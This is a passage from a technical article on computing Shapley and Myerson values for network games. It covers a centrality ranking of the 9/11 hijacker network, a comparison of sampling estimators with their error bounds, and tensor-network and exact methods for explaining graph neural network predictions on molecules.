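| 5 | Khalid al-Mihdhar | 0.1069 | 0.0002 |
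| 6 | Mahmoun Darkazanli | 0.1067 | 0.0058 |
| 7 | Zacarias Moussaoui | 0.1009 | 0.0014 |
| 8 | Nawaf al-Hazmi | 0.0995 | 0.0010 |
| 9 | Ramzi bin al-Shibh | 0.0985 | 0.0036 |
| 10 | Raed Hijazi | 0.0949 | 0.0859 |
| 11 | Hamza Alghamdi | 0.0090 | 0.0002 |

The paper offers no guarantee for these numbers, as van der Zanden and colleagues point out, but Hoeffding's inequality provides one because it also covers samples with fixed positions. With 95% confidence, all 69 estimates are within 0.04 of the true values. The gap between tenth and eleventh place is 0.086, so the sample identifies the top ten with the same confidence.

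The approximation does not settle the ranking of the top ten. Even the typical error, about 0.003, is larger than the gap between Atta and Khemais, and fourth, fifth and sixth place are within 0.0003 of each other. A run of 500,000 orders took four hours and left the same ten people at the top, but the paper does not report whether their ranking changed. The later exact calculation by van der Zanden and colleagues could settle the ranking, but their paper reports only the running time. Their code and data are public, so anyone could make the comparison.

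The ten values are all close to 1/10, probably because each of the ten is the only connection for somebody else. If so, once most people have arrived, the group is connected only if all ten are present, and the last of them to arrive raises the worth from 0 to 1. Each has about a one in ten chance of being last. The ranking within the ten would then depend on minor details of the network, and "ten indispensable connectors" would be a better summary than a list with Atta at the top.

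Adding people to the network changed the rankings far more than sampling errors could. Abdul Aziz al-Omari ranked first among the 19 hijackers and second in the network of 36, and Waleed Alshehri ranked third and fourth, but neither is among the top 15 in the larger network.

### Three estimators for the Myerson value

Any method for sampling Shapley values also works for the Myerson value when applied to the restricted game. *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* compared three ways of sampling.

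The first imitates random orders. It sets one player s aside, draws a size from 0 to n − 1, and draws a coalition of that size from the others. To reuse the draw for a player v already in the coalition, it replaces v with s. If s is player 4 and the draw is {1,3}, players 2 and 4 join {1,3}, player 1 joins {3,4}, and player 3 joins {1,4}.

The second estimator computes a player's contributions to very small and very large coalitions exactly and samples only the sizes in between. In its simplest form, the exact part covers only the cases where the player arrives first or last. For player 4 with squared sizes, these cases contribute 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 7 = 2. The program estimates the remaining 4/3 by sampling coalitions of one or two players.

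The third method draws a non-empty coalition uniformly at random and skips it if it is disconnected. Otherwise, it applies the formula of Skibski and colleagues, which uses only connected coalitions, and multiplies the result by 2^n − 1, the number of non-empty coalitions, to correct for the low probability of drawing each one.

All three are unbiased, but their noise differs enormously. For player 4, whose exact value is 10/3:

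| Estimator | Variance of one sample | Typical error after 1,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitated orders | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid, first and last positions exact | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Uniform coalitions | 331 | 0.57 |

The third estimator gets worse as the network grows. In its formula, each connected coalition with neighbours adds as much in total to its members' values as it subtracts from its neighbours' values. Only the coalition of all players, which has no neighbours, changes the sum of the values. Until the program draws that coalition, the estimates add up to 0 instead of the worth of the whole group. With 30 players, this takes about a billion draws on average. Computing that coalition's contribution exactly would easily fix this.

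### Error bounds for the Myerson value

The study also derives error bounds from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the range r of the contributions. A network can widen this range. In a star of five players where each connected coalition is worth its size squared, the hub adds 25 − 4 = 21 by joining the four leaves, whereas without a network no player ever adds more than 9. If all worths have the same sign, the study takes the largest worth as a safe range. That is correct for superadditive games whose worths are never negative, but not in general. If every non-empty connected coalition is worth 1, the same hub lowers the total from 4 to 1, a change three times the largest worth. The study's more cautious alternative, n times the largest absolute worth, can also be too small. If single players are worth 1 and all larger connected coalitions −1, the hub adds 1 by arriving first and −5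 by joining the four leaves, so the range is 6, but the alternative gives only 5. Doubling the alternative always gives a large enough range.

The general bound in the study is the one given above. The bounds for the three estimators contain what looks like a mistake, because they divide the range by m in an inequality that already allows for averaging. The result is a cube root:

$$m\ge\sqrt[3]{\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}}$$

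Player 4's contributions run from 1 to 7, so their range r is 6. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the correct bound gives about 6,640 samples, while its cube root gives only 19. With 19 samples, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value only about one time in seven.

The mistake also distorts the comparison between the methods. With 15 players, computing the first and last positions exactly reduces the required sample by a quarter, before counting any reduction in the range. The study's formula would give a 9% reduction, but according to its text the sample shrinks to (2/n)^(2/3) of its original size, or about a quarter.

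The experiments do not depend on these bounds. They used three kinds of 15-player network: scale-free networks, rings, and random networks in which each possible link exists with probability 0.4. They also used three kinds of game. In the first, each coalition's worth was a random number between 0 and its size. The second was superadditive, with a random gain of up to 3 for every merger. In the third, adding a player never lowered a coalition's worth but raised it by less and less as the coalition grew. The hybrid had the smallest errors, and sampling coalitions uniformly did worst even with the same running time, as the variances on the example network suggest.

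Fifteen players form only 32,767 non-empty coalitions, so no estimate is needed. The hybrid's advantage shrinks on larger networks. With 100 players, exact treatment of all coalitions of up to two players and the corresponding largest coalitions requires about a million worths and still leaves 94% of coalition sizes to be sampled. Treating only the first and last positions exactly takes almost no computation and is worth doing for networks of any size.

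### Explaining what a neural network relied on

Most recent work on these values aims to explain the predictions of graph neural networks, which are machine-learning models that take a network as input. In chemistry the input is usually a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. The model gives each atom a list of numbers, updates each list several times using the lists of neighbouring atoms, and combines the lists into a prediction, such as whether the substance causes mutations.

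To explain a model's prediction about a molecule, researchers treat the atoms as players. The worth of a coalition is the model's output when given only those atoms, usually with neutral values in place of the others, minus its output when given none. An atom's Shapley value is its share of the credit for the prediction. Calculating each worth takes one run of the model, so the number of runs largely determines the amount of computation.

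Connected coalitions came into this field through text. C-Shapley, which Jianbo Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, treats the words of a sentence as a chain and scores a word using only unbroken stretches of nearby words that contain it. Its weight for a stretch of s words is

$$\frac{2}{s(s+1)(s+2)}$$

which is what the formula for the Myerson value gives for a connected coalition of size s with two neighbours, one at each end. The idea is that words far apart matter to each other mostly through the words between them. By 2023 chemists were using the Myerson value itself for molecules, where the bonds supply the network and the connected coalitions are fragments of the molecule.

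Whether the Myerson value differs from the Shapley value depends on the model. The two are equal if removing an atom also removes its bonds and the model's output is a sum of one score for each atom. Separate fragments then cannot influence each other, so the worth of a disconnected coalition is the sum of the worths of its connected parts. The two values can differ if the model processes the sum further, or if removed atoms stay in place with neutral values and still pass information along.

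### Exact values from the model's short reach

GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method from 2025, uses the fact that an atom's final score depends only on nearby atoms, which are those within three links if the model runs three rounds of updates. All other atoms are null players for that score, so any coalition that contains one of them has dividend 0. If the prediction is a sum of the scores, only coalitions that fit inside some atom's three-link neighbourhood can have nonzero dividends. In the middle of a long chain, such a neighbourhood has seven atoms and 128 coalitions, regardless of the chain's length.

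Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) measured the extent of this in *TN-SHAP-G*, using molecules from a data set on mutations. The number of model runs depends mainly on the size of the largest neighbourhood.

| Atoms | Largest neighbourhood | Model runs | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 12 | 4,096 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 10 | 2,607 | 1.7 |
| 36 | 13 | 17,037 | 12.7 |
| 41 | 16 | 86,319 | 171 |
| 47 | 17 | 286,782 | 928 |

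The method needed 287,000 runs for the molecule with 47 atoms, far fewer than the roughly 1.4 × 10^14 needed to evaluate every coalition. But each extra atom in the largest neighbourhood can double the computation, and the method ran out of memory on large protein networks in these experiments.

### Replacing the game with a simpler one

Another way to save model runs is to learn the values or the game from examples. In *Going with the Flow*, Kempinski and Kachman (2025) trained graph neural networks to predict Banzhaf values for network flow games, so a new network requires no sampling. For games with 20 players, the training values were estimates from 10,000 random coalitions.

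Heidari and Rabusseau instead fit a simplified copy of one particular game. They treat the worths of all coalitions as a table with 2^n entries and approximate it with a tensor network, a set of small tables that multiply together to give the large one. Each node has its own small table, with one part for when the node is in the coalition and one for when it is out. The tables at the two ends of each link share an index with χ possible values. To approximate a coalition's worth, the program picks the matching part of each table, multiplies the entries and adds up the products over all index values.

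The required χ depends on how much information about one side of a link is needed on the other. For the simplest connectivity game on a tree, χ = 3 is enough to reproduce every worth exactly, because only three states on the far side of a link matter: no members there, a single connected part that reaches the link, or a finished coalition that doesn't reach it. Any other arrangement makes the coalition worth 0. Van der Zanden and colleagues use much the same groups to count connected coalitions.

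The copy's Shapley values need no further model runs. Suppose every other player is present independently with probability t, and let g(t) be the average contribution of player i. The Shapley value is the average of g(t) over all t from 0 to 1. For player 4 of the example network in the simplest connectivity game,

$$g(t)=(1-t)^3-2t(1-t)^2-t^2(1-t),\qquad \int_0^1 g(t)\,dt=\frac14-\frac16-\frac1{12}=0$$

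With n players, g is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so its values at n points determine it. Computing these values takes time proportional to χ^(tw+1), where tw is the width of the tree decomposition the program uses. If the copy is within ε of the true game on every coalition, its Shapley values are within 2ε of the true ones. But training minimises the average squared error on a sample, which does not bound the largest error.

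The published design needs a table of 2 × χ^d entries for a node with d links, so it suits molecules much better than covert networks with a central organiser. The table is manageable for an atom with four bonds, but Samudra, with 15 contacts, would need one with about two billion entries even at χ = 4.

On molecules with up to 20 atoms, the copy's Shapley values had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the exact ones, where 1 means the two lists are proportional. Heidari and Rabusseau report that the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer model runs than sampling.

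The comparison with GraphSHAP-IQ is less clear. In the main timing test, a single explanation of a molecule took 198 seconds on average with the copy and 12 seconds with GraphSHAP-IQ, and the copy took less total time only after more than 20 repeated queries about the same molecule. A version with less training took about 4 seconds to fit and overtook GraphSHAP-IQ after about five queries. However, repeated queries seem unnecessary, since a program can store exact values after computing them once.

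### A Myerson test on three molecules

Heidari and Rabusseau also computed Myerson values to show that the method is not restricted to one kind of game. They took 20 molecules from a data set for detecting benzene rings, but could compute exact Myerson values for only three.

| Atoms | Cosine similarity | Seconds with the copy | Seconds for exact values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 0.988 | 0.76 | 168.9 |
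| 13 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 0.912 | 0.05 | 1.6 |

The mean similarity is 0.965, but three molecules are far too few to estimate how accurate the method usually is. The smallest molecule has the lowest similarity, 0.912, which means that even after the best possible rescaling, the remaining error is 41% as large as the list of values. The fit to that molecule's worths explained 99.3% of their variation, so a good fit does not guarantee good Myerson values. One reason may be that the restricted worth of a coalition is a sum over several parts, and the errors in those parts can add up too.

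The speed comparison is no stronger. Heidari and Rabusseau do not say whether the 0.76 seconds include fitting the copy, but they probably do not, since fitting took 4 seconds on average for similar molecules. The exact method was probably brute force, because if the program ran the model on every coalition, the exact times work out at about 10 milliseconds per coalition for 14 atoms (16,384 coalitions) and nearly the same for 13.

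Myerson values require only the connected coalitions. A benzene ring with a chain of eight atoms attached also has 14 atoms, but only 195 connected coalitions, which would take about 2 seconds at the same speed. In the paper's low-data setting of ten coalitions per atom, fitting the copy would use 140 model runs on that molecule. For molecules this small, running the model on every connected coalition gives exact values with a similar number of runs. The copy could save computation on molecules with many more connected coalitions, but the paper has no exact Myerson values for those to check it against.
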